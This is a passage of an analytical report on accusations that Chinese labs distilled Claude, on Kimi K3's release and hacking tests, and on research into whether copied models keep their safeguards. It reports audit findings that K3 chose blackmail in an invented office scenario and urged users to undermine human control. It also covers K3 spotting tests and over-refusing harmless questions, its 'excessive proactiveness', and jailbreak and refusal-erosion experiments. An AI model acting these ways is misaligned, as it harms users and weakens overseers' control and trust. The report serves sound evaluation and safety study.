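A transfer station hides the customer, so identifying the customer depends on mistakes and patterns. In February Anthropic said that it had matched internet addresses, the technical details attached to requests, and the infrastructure behind them, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same people on their platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.

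Anthropic could check its attribution of the MiniMax campaign against later events because it noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. It compared the campaign's timing with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch shows that somebody was watching Anthropic's releases closely, but any heavy user of Claude might move to a better model in a day. The match with the product plans is better evidence that MiniMax was involved.

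In September Anthropic again claimed "high confidence" but explained less about how it had reached its conclusions. It also reported that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If three laboratories use one transfer station, both the accusation and the counts depend on Anthropic correctly deciding which one sent each request, and a mistake could attribute millions of exchanges to the wrong company.

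Outsiders cannot repeat this work, so readers have to trust Anthropic on who sent the requests. For a dating-app fraud described elsewhere in the September report, Anthropic published domain names and network addresses that other investigators can look up. It published nothing similar for the distillation campaigns. It has reasons to withhold such details, since they would show the laboratories how it caught them and might expose customers' data.

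Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Outsiders have to trust Anthropic even more on this claim, because its logs would not normally show the training itself. They could show someone preparing training data, especially if that person used Claude to write the software for it.

### What the joint advisory adds

Two days before Anthropic's September report, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from late 2024 onwards: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The accusation covers OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as well as Claude. Anthropic's three disclosures do not mention StepFun, but they include Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are not among the agencies' six.

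Some of the three agencies' evidence is not independent, so their repeating the accusation is weaker confirmation than it seems. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies refer to industry disclosures about networks with tens of thousands of accounts. They also repeat Anthropic's account, published in February, of MiniMax changing its target within 24 hours. The material on StepFun and on other American companies' models must come from somewhere else, and the agencies may have intelligence they cannot publish.

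Their lists of models contain other oddities besides the dates in DeepSeek's. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model under a permissive licence. Anyone may download it and train on its answers, so it is strange to find it on a list of models used improperly. The list also includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for one Google model. These entries suggest that someone compiled the lists from records of which models the companies used, without checking whether each use was improper. They do not show that the main accusation is false.

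The agencies say that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a probability between 55 and 80 per cent. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that awareness does not mean the government directed the campaigns, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory. A government can easily know about a practice that its own newspapers discuss. A claim that Beijing ordered the companies to do it or paid for it would be much stronger.

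The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI development. The agencies base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much material a company collected, but the material's importance depends on how much worse the company's models would have been without it. The advisory also recommends defences for American companies, including quietly altering the answers they give to suspected distillers.

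### The replies

The accused companies have mostly said nothing. According to The Next Web, none of the six answered requests for comment on the advisory. According to 林, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September report, and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry sent outside office hours. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on the June letter. Silence is weak evidence either way, because a lawyer would probably advise even an innocent company not to discuss its training data during a trade dispute.

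Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) carries the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's statement on the advisory. The ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the claims "unfounded accusations and smears".

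These replies defend distillation in general, which Anthropic and the agencies also accept as legitimate, but they do not address the false accounts or stolen cards. The comparison with American companies that distil Chinese open-weight models misses the main complaint, because those companies usually have a licence to do so. The commerce ministry's statement does not answer the charge about users' conversations, because Anthropic published that charge the day after the ministry spoke.

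Chinese commentators have raised a better objection, that Anthropic is poorly placed to judge how others obtain their data. 凤凰网's *阿里一周两次硬刚美国* (2026), a fiercely pro-Alibaba article, points to the more than $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay after downloading over 7 million pirated books. It also says that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes identified itself as Qwen or DeepSeek, and treats this as a sign that Anthropic had copied them. This is weak evidence of copying, as it was when DeepSeek's V3 identified itself as ChatGPT. It is fair to criticize Anthropic for downloading the books, but that has no bearing on whether Alibaba used false accounts.

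Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, took a middle position in July. According to 林, he told Axios that distillation was valuable for learning, but that anyone who broke privacy rules or a contract should answer for it. Nvidia wants to sell more chips in China.

### How much distillation explains

Anthropic said in February that the rapid progress of these laboratories depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. This claim supports Anthropic's case for limits on chip exports to China. The limits look ineffective if Chinese laboratories caught up through better engineering, but they may be working if the laboratories got around them by copying. Anthropic makes this argument openly, so its estimate of how much copying matters is not neutral.

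Many people who have studied the question give more credit to Chinese engineers. The two people familiar with Chinese developers who spoke to Reuters said distillation was only one of several factors. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, researchers pointed to missing evidence and to the model's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). SCSP, which wants tougher action against distillation, also recognises "genuine Chinese engineering gains". The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, conceded in April that foreign copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

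The timing gives some support to this view. Using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks, SCSP estimates that the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023 and only about 3 in January 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before any copying that has been documented in detail. The lead then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, when the alleged campaigns were well under way. But earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and Microsoft had already seen suspicious traffic in 2024. American models were also improving quickly in 2025, so the Chinese ones might have fallen further behind without distillation. SCSP warns that the trend cannot be used to separate the causes.

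DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in the supervised stage of training R1. If Alibaba threw away 99 of every 100 exchanges, it would still have 1.5 million, more than enough for a whole stage of that kind. But a language model gets most of its knowledge from an earlier stage that uses far more text. If each exchange contained 1,000 usable tokens, all 151 million would come to 151 billion tokens, about 0.4 per cent of the roughly 36 trillion that Alibaba reported using to train its 2025 Qwen3 models.

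A small share of the data can still have a large effect, because the later stages of training teach a model how to use what it knows. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected, but it gives no scores or sample sizes. The small gains that Chi and colleagues found from plain imitation were in everyday chat.

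A laboratory also cannot learn from Claude's answers alone how Anthropic designed its models or kept its chips in use, so it has to work those out for itself. DeepSeek's V2 model, from May 2024, used a new design that greatly reduced the memory needed for long texts, and DeepSeek published the design for others to copy. However, it is becoming harder to separate a laboratory's own design work from Claude's help, because Anthropic says that Alibaba's staff used Claude in research on model design. This was ordinary use of a programming assistant, though Anthropic would have refused Alibaba as a customer.

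Distillation plausibly helped several Chinese laboratories, particularly with programming and long tasks. The published evidence does not establish that it was the core of their work. Only the laboratories can settle whether it was, by repeating a training run without Claude's answers.

### Testing a model with an undisclosed teacher

Relaying could make a safety test misleading. If an evaluator sent dangerous requests to Kimi through its online service and Moonshot passed some of them to Claude, the evaluator could mistake Claude's refusals for Kimi's. Anyone who then downloaded Kimi's weights would get a model that the evaluator had never properly tested. No one has reported that this happened in a published evaluation. Reviewers can avoid the problem by testing the weights on their own computers, but not if the developer offers the model only online.

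A student model's weaknesses are also harder to predict when its teacher is hidden. If reviewers knew that Qwen had learned from Opus 4.6, they could check whether both models make the same mistakes. They could also avoid using Claude to grade Qwen's answers, since a grader may favour answers that resemble its own. Without knowing that two models are related, reviewers may treat them as independent, and companies that use one to check the other may miss errors that both models make.

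Training on relayed sessions could also expose private data. Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text, so a model might repeat some of the passwords and names in the sessions to strangers if its developer hadn't removed them. A reviewer who knew that the data included customers' programming sessions would know to test for this.

Sometimes even the developer may not know which model produced its training data. Uren reports that some transfer stations charge for a top American model but secretly send the request to a cheaper one. A laboratory that buys their transcripts could believe it is training on Claude when much of the text comes from a Chinese open-weight model. It could then unknowingly give a reviewer wrong information about where the data came from.

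## Kimi K3: an accusation, a safety test and an open release

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. With 2.8 trillion weights, it would be the largest open-weight model so far. In Moonshot's own tests, it beat most rivals but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens. Taboga notes that, unlike DeepSeek with R1, Moonshot did not price its model as a cheap substitute.

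Within a week the White House had accused Moonshot of copying Fable, and British and American testers had published an assessment of how well K3 could hack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable for all users after the US government applies export controls |
| 1 July | Fable returns |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases K3 through its apps and API |
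| 22 July | Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accuses Moonshot |
| 23 July | UK AISI and CAISI publish their assessment |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights and a technical report |

### The accusation and the dates

Kratsios alleged in a post on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable on a large scale and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation a "heist". *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

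The best-known reply came from a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, whose post Shen quotes: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Xian was counting from 1 July, which is a little unfair, because Anthropic had launched Fable 37 days before K3 came out. Three days after Fable's launch, the export controls barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. Moonshot could therefore have collected Fable's answers on about 18 days, the three before the shutdown and the 15 that Xian counted.

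Xian's point, made as a joke, is only that nobody could train a whole model on Fable in that time. This does not rule out a smaller use of Fable or the use of older Claude models.

Other AI experts called the accusation "political" and "reckless". Some added that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. The copyright objection is about whether distillation counts as theft, and has no bearing on whether Moonshot did it or whether doing so broke Anthropic's terms.

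Moonshot is open about having studied Fable closely. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), compares K3 with Fable on more than 30 benchmarks. Many of Fable's scores come from public leaderboards, but others needed new runs, including three on a test of how well a model can train another one. Someone therefore ran Fable for Moonshot's comparison, even though Anthropic does not sell access in China. Developers routinely test their rivals' models, but such runs might look suspicious in Anthropic's logs even if Moonshot never used them to train K3.

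### What K3 could have learned from Fable in 37 days

Nathan Lambert, who works on training open models, made the most detailed objection in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He accepts that Chinese developers distil American models, but argues that Fable arrived too late to have mattered for K3.

It depends on the order in which Moonshot trained the model. Diogenes and Oratis, in *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on Moonshot's 47-page technical report, describe the stages:

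1. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection.
2. Supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce worked examples.
3. Reinforcement learning, which produced nine specialist versions for different subjects and levels of reasoning effort.
4. A final distillation, in which one model learned from all the specialists.

Fable can have had almost no part in the first stage. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active weight and each token. K3 uses about 104 billion of its weights for any one token. If Moonshot used 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, the run needed

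C ≈ 6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁵ operations

This would take about 65 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that peak. The numbers of tokens and chips are guesses, and a bigger cluster would be faster. But Moonshot also needed time for the other three stages. K3's training data reportedly ended in early 2026, months before Fable existed, according to *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the release.

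Lambert thinks a teacher helps most with supervised fine-tuning, for which developers typically use around a million prompts with high-quality answers. Collecting a million answers in 18 days means about 56,000 a day, far fewer than the 2.2 million exchanges a day that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. If each example ran to 5,000 tokens, the same 10,000 chips could train on the whole set in under 15 minutes.

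But fine-tuning comes near the beginning of training, and the nine specialists start from the fine-tuned model. To get the full benefit of new examples, Moonshot would have had to repeat the reinforcement learning and the final distillation. Lambert calls fine-tuning "the start of a long, strenuous process" and concludes that Fable, as a teacher, "likely had no impact" on K3, though it could help later models.

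A teacher can also grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts that Moonshot could afford to use Fable this way, since the student produces an enormous number of answers, and he thinks a better grader would not have helped much. He is also skeptical of Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek used Claude in this kind of training, because the number of samples was very small.

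The last stage offers even less room for the use of Fable. In this kind of distillation, the student model generates an answer, and the teacher model usually supplies the probability it would have given each token. Moonshot could get those probabilities from its own specialist models, but probably not from Fable.

Moonshot could still have used Fable late in the process, for example by collecting a few thousand of its answers in July to correct a particular weakness. That would have broken Anthropic's terms, but it would explain very little of K3's ability.

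Mowshowitz disagrees about Fable. He thinks distillation from Claude, "likely largely from Fable", is clearly part of the explanation for K3, though nowhere near all of it. His evidence is thin. He finds the timing suggestive and notes that K3 scored almost as well as Claude on a test of whether models flatter their users. One user he quotes thought K3 had picked up the bad habits of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. If those habits came from distillation, that suggests K3 was distilled from models older than Fable.

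### Older Claude models as the teacher

By concentrating on Fable, Kratsios made the version of the accusation that was easiest to mock. The accusation is much more plausible if the teachers were older Claude models. In February, Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of copying Claude, and most of the exchanges it has reported took place between May and July, when K3 was probably in its later stages of training. The joint advisory in September also accused Moonshot, and said the campaigns it described began in late 2024. Lambert's objection about dates does not apply to a campaign that began that early.

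The contribution of older Claude models is a separate question. Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to, because reinforcement learning now produces more of a model's final performance. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open-weight models are now good enough to replace Claude as teachers. According to Mowshowitz, Dean Ball of OpenAI, which has its own complaints about Chinese distillation, wrote that K3's performance could not be "explained away by distillation".

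Mowshowitz also cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind the American frontier. Its later training looked closer to the frontier, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to distillation. This pattern is consistent with Moonshot having copied Claude's answers, but also with it having had fewer chips for pre-training and unusually good reinforcement learning.

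Some of K3's progress came from design work, which Moonshot could not have copied from Claude's answers. K3 is divided into 896 small networks, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), says changes to the design, data and training together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2.

Diogenes and Oratis highlight one change Moonshot made for K3. The model keeps a running memory of the text that fades as new tokens arrive, and during training the program has to divide by the fraction that remains. In an earlier Moonshot model, that fraction could get so close to zero that the result was too large for the chip's number format, so the program used a slower method for part of the calculation. For K3, Moonshot limited the fading so that at least e⁻⁵ of the memory remains after each token. Over a block of 16 tokens, the result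 therefore can't exceed e⁸⁰, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴, which is below the format's maximum of about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The chips can now do the whole calculation with their fastest circuits.

### The hacking tests

In their joint preliminary assessment, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested only K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They used two tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and tests whether it can turn each one into a working attack. The model starts by reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, then tries to read and change memory it should not touch, and finally to run any code it chooses on the target's machine. This last step, called arbitrary code execution, is the most serious because it can give an attacker control of the machine.

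The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a way in must complete 32 steps to take over the network, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to do. Each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
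| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

In June, the most capable open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. K3 was clearly better, but still well behind the American models.

The score of zero on 41 tasks is a little less reassuring than it looks, because a model that succeeded about 7 per cent of the time would have a one-in-twenty chance of failing them all. The single complete network attack is harder to dismiss, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt really has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten more would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once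 someone gave it access.

Real networks are usually harder to attack, though. The simulated one had no defenders or security software, and its designers had put in a path for the attacker to find. A model could also set off any number of alarms without penalty. In a real company, the first few failed attempts might alert the security team.

K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. The testers ran the American companies' closed models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have, to measure the most that each model could do. The comparison therefore shows how far K3 trailed in ability, but not how much help a criminal could get from each service. For some attacks, the freely available K3 might have been more useful than a stronger American model that refused. Mowshowitz mentions users who praised K3 for completing a defensive security task that Sol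 and Fable had refused.

The two bodies could run only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate was less certain than those for the other models, which were based on more tests. Some commentators wondered whether K3 was weak at hacking because it had learned from a teacher model that refuses such work, but these tests could not determine that.

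### What Moonshot said about safety

Moonshot's launch post reports no safety tests, but one of the three limitations it lists, "excessive proactiveness", matters for safety. Because Moonshot trained K3 mainly for long, difficult tasks, the model "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when instructions are unclear. This is merely annoying in a chatbot, but an agent with access to a company's files could delete or send something its user never meant it to touch. Moonshot advises users to write stricter limits into K3's instructions, which leaves prevention to users who may not have read the post.

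The technical report and the weights followed eleven days later. The report's abstract is about design and performance. Diogenes and Oratis include a cyber-capability evaluation in their summary of K3's results, so hacking received at least some attention. According to Mowshowitz, Moonshot did not submit K3 to the White House's voluntary 30-day review of new models.

### Independent tests of Kimi models

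In November 2025, before anyone accused Moonshot over K3, American officials at CAISI evaluated an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. It solved 40 per cent of one set of hacking problems, compared with 73.5 per cent for GPT-5. CAISI also asked it politically sensitive questions in four languages. Its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with only 7 per cent for its answers in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

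Yong, Mahajan and colleagues later published *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026). The most detailed public study of K3's behaviour is Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, published on 10 August 2026. Agarwal tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, where the model reasoned before it answered and Moonshot's filter was running. Agarwal also tested the published weights on the servers of Together, another hosting company, with reasoning off and no filter.

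| Test | Moonshot's service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chose blackmail in an invented office scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score under pressure to mislead (1 is best) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Tried to persuade a user to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Tried to persuade a user towards plainly harmful ends | 0% | 58% |
| Refused harmless questions | 70% | 4% |
| Refused unsafe questions | 98% | 86.5% |

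On most of these measures the service looks much safer than the weights, but it was also nearly useless for some legitimate questions. Agarwal found that many harmless prompts got empty answers, which suggests that the filter blocked them rather than K3 itself. Someone who tested only Moonshot's service would have credited K3 with caution that it doesn't show when another company hosts it.

The other differences are harder to explain, because Agarwal changed the filter and the reasoning at the same time. K3 may be more honest when it reasons first, or the filter may have removed its worst answers. Running the published weights with reasoning on would help separate these explanations. The audit's appendix also gives different figures from its main text for some of the refusal and blackmail results, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

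Agarwal read 100 transcripts of the blackmail test and found that K3 had recognised the scenario as a test in every one. In 53 it named Anthropic, which devised the original version. K3 could have read about Anthropic's study on the web, where it had been public for a year, so the naming need not be a trace of distillation from Claude. Because K3 recognised the test, its low rates of blackmail are less reassuring, since a model may behave differently when it doesn't think it is being tested. Recognising the test did not always stop K3 from choosing blackmail either. With the published weights, it recognised the scenario 91 per cent of the time and still chose blackmail in about a quarter of the runs.

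Agarwal also ran a standard set of jailbreaking prompts. K3 scored 0.048, where 0 is best, about the same as GPT-4o and better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.203. This is compatible with UK AISI and CAISI's finding that K3's safeguards did not stop it from working on attacks. The jailbreaking prompts mostly ask outright for something harmful, while writing an exploit takes many small steps that look like ordinary programming. A model can reliably refuse openly harmful requests and still help with those steps.

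Nobody has published a thorough test of whether K3 could help someone make a biological weapon. Agarwal gave it 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that could be misused, and it got 88.9 per cent right, against 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o, which was two years old by then. Answering exam questions correctly doesn't show that a model could guide someone through laboratory work. During this work OpenAI cancelled Agarwal's key for its models, citing prohibited biological use, so rules meant to stop misuse can also hinder the people checking for it.

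Agarwal sent the findings to Moonshot on 6 August and had received no reply when the audit appeared. Each test was a single exchange without tools, so the results do not show how K3 behaves during the long tasks Moonshot built it for.

### After the weights came out

UK AISI and CAISI published their results four days before Moonshot released the weights, but neither had the power to delay the release. Moonshot went ahead on schedule, and it had commercial reasons to do so. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that giving K3 away could spread it far beyond Moonshot's own computers. Those computers were already overloaded, and the company had stopped taking new subscribers within days of the launch.

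Until 27 July Moonshot could see what people asked K3 to do, close the accounts of those who misused it, and tighten the filter if testers found a problem. It can still do this for its own customers, but it cannot see other users' requests. Agarwal's audit indicates that these users could use K3 without the filter within two weeks of the release.

The licence gives Moonshot only limited control. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) allows use of the model free of charge, on terms that Diogenes and Oratis describe as more restrictive than the common MIT licence. The terms will probably bind a company with a legal department but won't deter a criminal who wants to break into a hospital network.

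K3's size is a stronger restraint. In the compressed form that Moonshot published, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so it takes eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 chips. Few individuals have that much hardware, so most people will use K3 through a hosting company. A government could require those companies to screen requests and watch for attacks, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their own models. These checks would not stop a state agency or a well-funded criminal group that has its own chips, and such hardware gets cheaper over time.

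Even the original test results will become less useful as other people train K3 further. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model that Moonshot released, and a modified copy might well complete more than one network attack in ten.

The release did help outside reviewers. Agarwal could separate K3's behaviour from that of Moonshot's filter only because the weights were available elsewhere, and no outsider could have done the same with Fable.

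Mowshowitz put the chance that people would come to regret the release at about 10 per cent, and the chance that it was a serious mistake at about 2 per cent. These are one commentator's guesses, made before the weights came out. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-weight Qwen model and promised to release its weights too, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Persuading Moonshot alone to wait would therefore not have achieved much.

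## Experiments on whether a copied model keeps its teacher's safeguards

In February 2026 Anthropic said illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. By September it had dropped the qualification and wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the safeguards "do not transfer", but it still described no test of whether a copied model refuses dangerous requests. Other researchers have run such tests, mostly on open-weight models with fewer than ten billion weights, but none of the tests used a copy of Claude.

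The claim that copying doesn't preserve safeguards could mean that a student model doesn't learn its teacher's refusals, or that it loses refusals it already had. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to test the student before and after training, and preferably compare it with a second student trained on harmless answers from another source.

### How refusals drop out of the training data

Training a student model on a provider's transcripts does not give it the provider's filters. If Anthropic's software blocks an answer, the transcript may contain a notice of the block, and a student trained on such notices might learn to print them.

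The teacher's own refusals appear as text. But a laboratory that wants programming answers has little reason to send requests that the teacher would refuse, and a burst of dangerous requests could draw attention to its accounts.

Suppose that a laboratory collects 100,000 exchanges with Claude, and that Claude refused in 2,000 of them, perhaps because a security question looked like an attack. The laboratory wants worked solutions, so it filters the answers by whether they solve the task, which removes all 2,000 refusals. The student then trains on 98,000 examples in which the teacher always helped, and none of them keeps the student's existing tendency to refuse from weakening during training.

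Keeping the 2,000 refusals might not help much. If a refusal is 50 tokens long and an ordinary answer is 1,000, the refusals are 2 per cent of the examples but only about 0.1 per cent of the tokens. They would also mostly train the student to refuse borderline security questions, which is quite different from refusing a request for a nerve agent.

### The medical-model experiment

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) tried something close to what Anthropic describes. They sent 48,000 harmless medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and saw only its text output. They then trained Meta's LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 of the answers, at an estimated cost of $12.

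The experiment tested the teacher and the student with 50 handwritten requests, such as how to forge a medical licence, and 5,000 more that another model generated. A safety classifier evaluated the answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers to the 50 requests | Unsafe answers to the 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 66% | 49% |
| LLaMA-3 8B before training | 46% | 48% |
| LLaMA-3 8B after training | 86% | 65% |

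The student became much less safe after training on answers to harmless questions. But the experiment is a poor test of whether a teacher's safeguards get lost, because the teacher, Meditron, had few safeguards to begin with. Meditron did worse on the 50 requests than the student had before the copying.

The measurements are also flawed. Jahan and Sun report that Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14 per cent of the 50 requests, yet the classifier labelled 66 per cent of its responses unsafe. At least half of its responses must therefore have been counted as both unsafe and not substantive.

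The student also didn't copy Meditron very well. By one measure of similarity in meaning, its answers to ordinary medical questions were less similar to Meditron's after training (0.42) than before (0.50), though another measure put them slightly closer. Jahan and Sun didn't train a comparison student on harmless medical answers from another source, so the damage may have had little to do with Meditron.

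### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without a teacher model in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took three small chatbots that their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and trained them further on Dolly, a public collection of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers written by people. One version of each chatbot learned from the written answers alone. Another also learned to match the output probabilities of a larger chatbot from the same family.

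The researchers then tried two standard collections of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. These are the percentages that succeeded:

| Student and test | Before training | Written answers only | Written answers and a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
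| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

Refusals weakened in every case, with or without a teacher. For Llama on HarmBench, they weakened clearly more with the teacher, but in half the cases they weakened very slightly less. Much of the damage that people attribute to distillation therefore seems to come from further training of any kind. A developer that had never used Claude could weaken its own chatbot's refusals by training it further on its own harmless data.

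The format of the training text mattered more than the teacher did. Chatbots learn to expect special markers around each turn in a conversation. When Budathoki and colleagues left these markers out of the training text, the distilled Gemma's figure on SORRY-Bench rose only to 19.2 per cent, compared with 51.4 per cent with the markers in. Perhaps a chatbot's refusals are partly tied to the markers, so training without them disturbs the refusals less. Even without the markers, though, Llama's figure on HarmBench rose to 29.8 per cent.

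A copied model doesn't always lose its teacher's safeguards. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, trained fresh copies (the students) of two chatbots (the teachers) on the teachers' answers to at most 1,000 harmless prompts. One student gave unsafe answers to 2 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 1 for its teacher, and the other gave 6, compared with 4. The training set was small, though, and each student started with its teacher's refusals. So the refusals survived the training, but the students didn't need to learn them from their teachers.

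### When the training data includes refusals

Training a model on its teacher's refusals, an obvious way to pass on safeguards, can make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and trained three open-weight chatbots on its answers. On a separate set of prompts, Gemma's rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0 to 21.6 per cent, Qwen's from 5.7 to 8.3, and Llama's from 12.5 to 13.9, though Llama's rise could be chance. The rate for o1-mini itself was 3.1 per cent.

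Zhang and colleagues partly blamed o1-mini's more careful answers, which discussed a sensitive subject without giving dangerous information. Another model classed about a third of the training set as answers of this kind. When the researchers removed them, two of the chatbots gave unsafe answers less often. A small student may learn to discuss sensitive subjects without learning to judge where to stop.

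*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a similar failure with DeepSeek's R1. Students trained on R1's safe responses still produced harmful ones, and the researchers traced this to the reasoning that came before the answers. In some examples the reasoning did not identify the request as harmful, and in others it included harmful details. A laboratory that harvests reasoning traces could have this problem even if it threw out every unsafe final answer.

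Students pick up a teacher's refusals more readily when they are trained on its output probabilities rather than its text alone. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained certain trigger words. They then distilled the teachers into students using ordinary instructions, with no examples of the triggered refusals. Students trained only on the teacher's text refused about 1 per cent of the triggered requests, hardly more than before training. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities refused 57.5 per cent on average, with a high of 85.5 per cent.

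If a teacher model gives "Sorry" a 2 per cent chance of being the first word of its answer to an ordinary question, about one in fifty of its answers to that question will start with the word. A student model trained on the teacher's probabilities gets the 2 per cent figure every time, and can learn which questions raise it.

This is a problem for the safety of models copied from Claude or GPT, because the owners of those two models usually keep the probabilities hidden. A company that distils its own model doesn't have this problem. However, the experiment used an artificial refusal, triggered by arbitrary words, and its largest model had about four billion weights. Mansurov and colleagues did not test whether ordinary refusals of dangerous requests would pass to the copy in the same way.

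Developers can also design distillation to pass on safety. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that researchers had steered to refuse nearly every request. It reports that the students took on the teacher's safety without its tendency to refuse harmless requests.

### Subliminal learning

A student can learn more than what its training text is visibly about, contrary to the assumption made so far. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second copy then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

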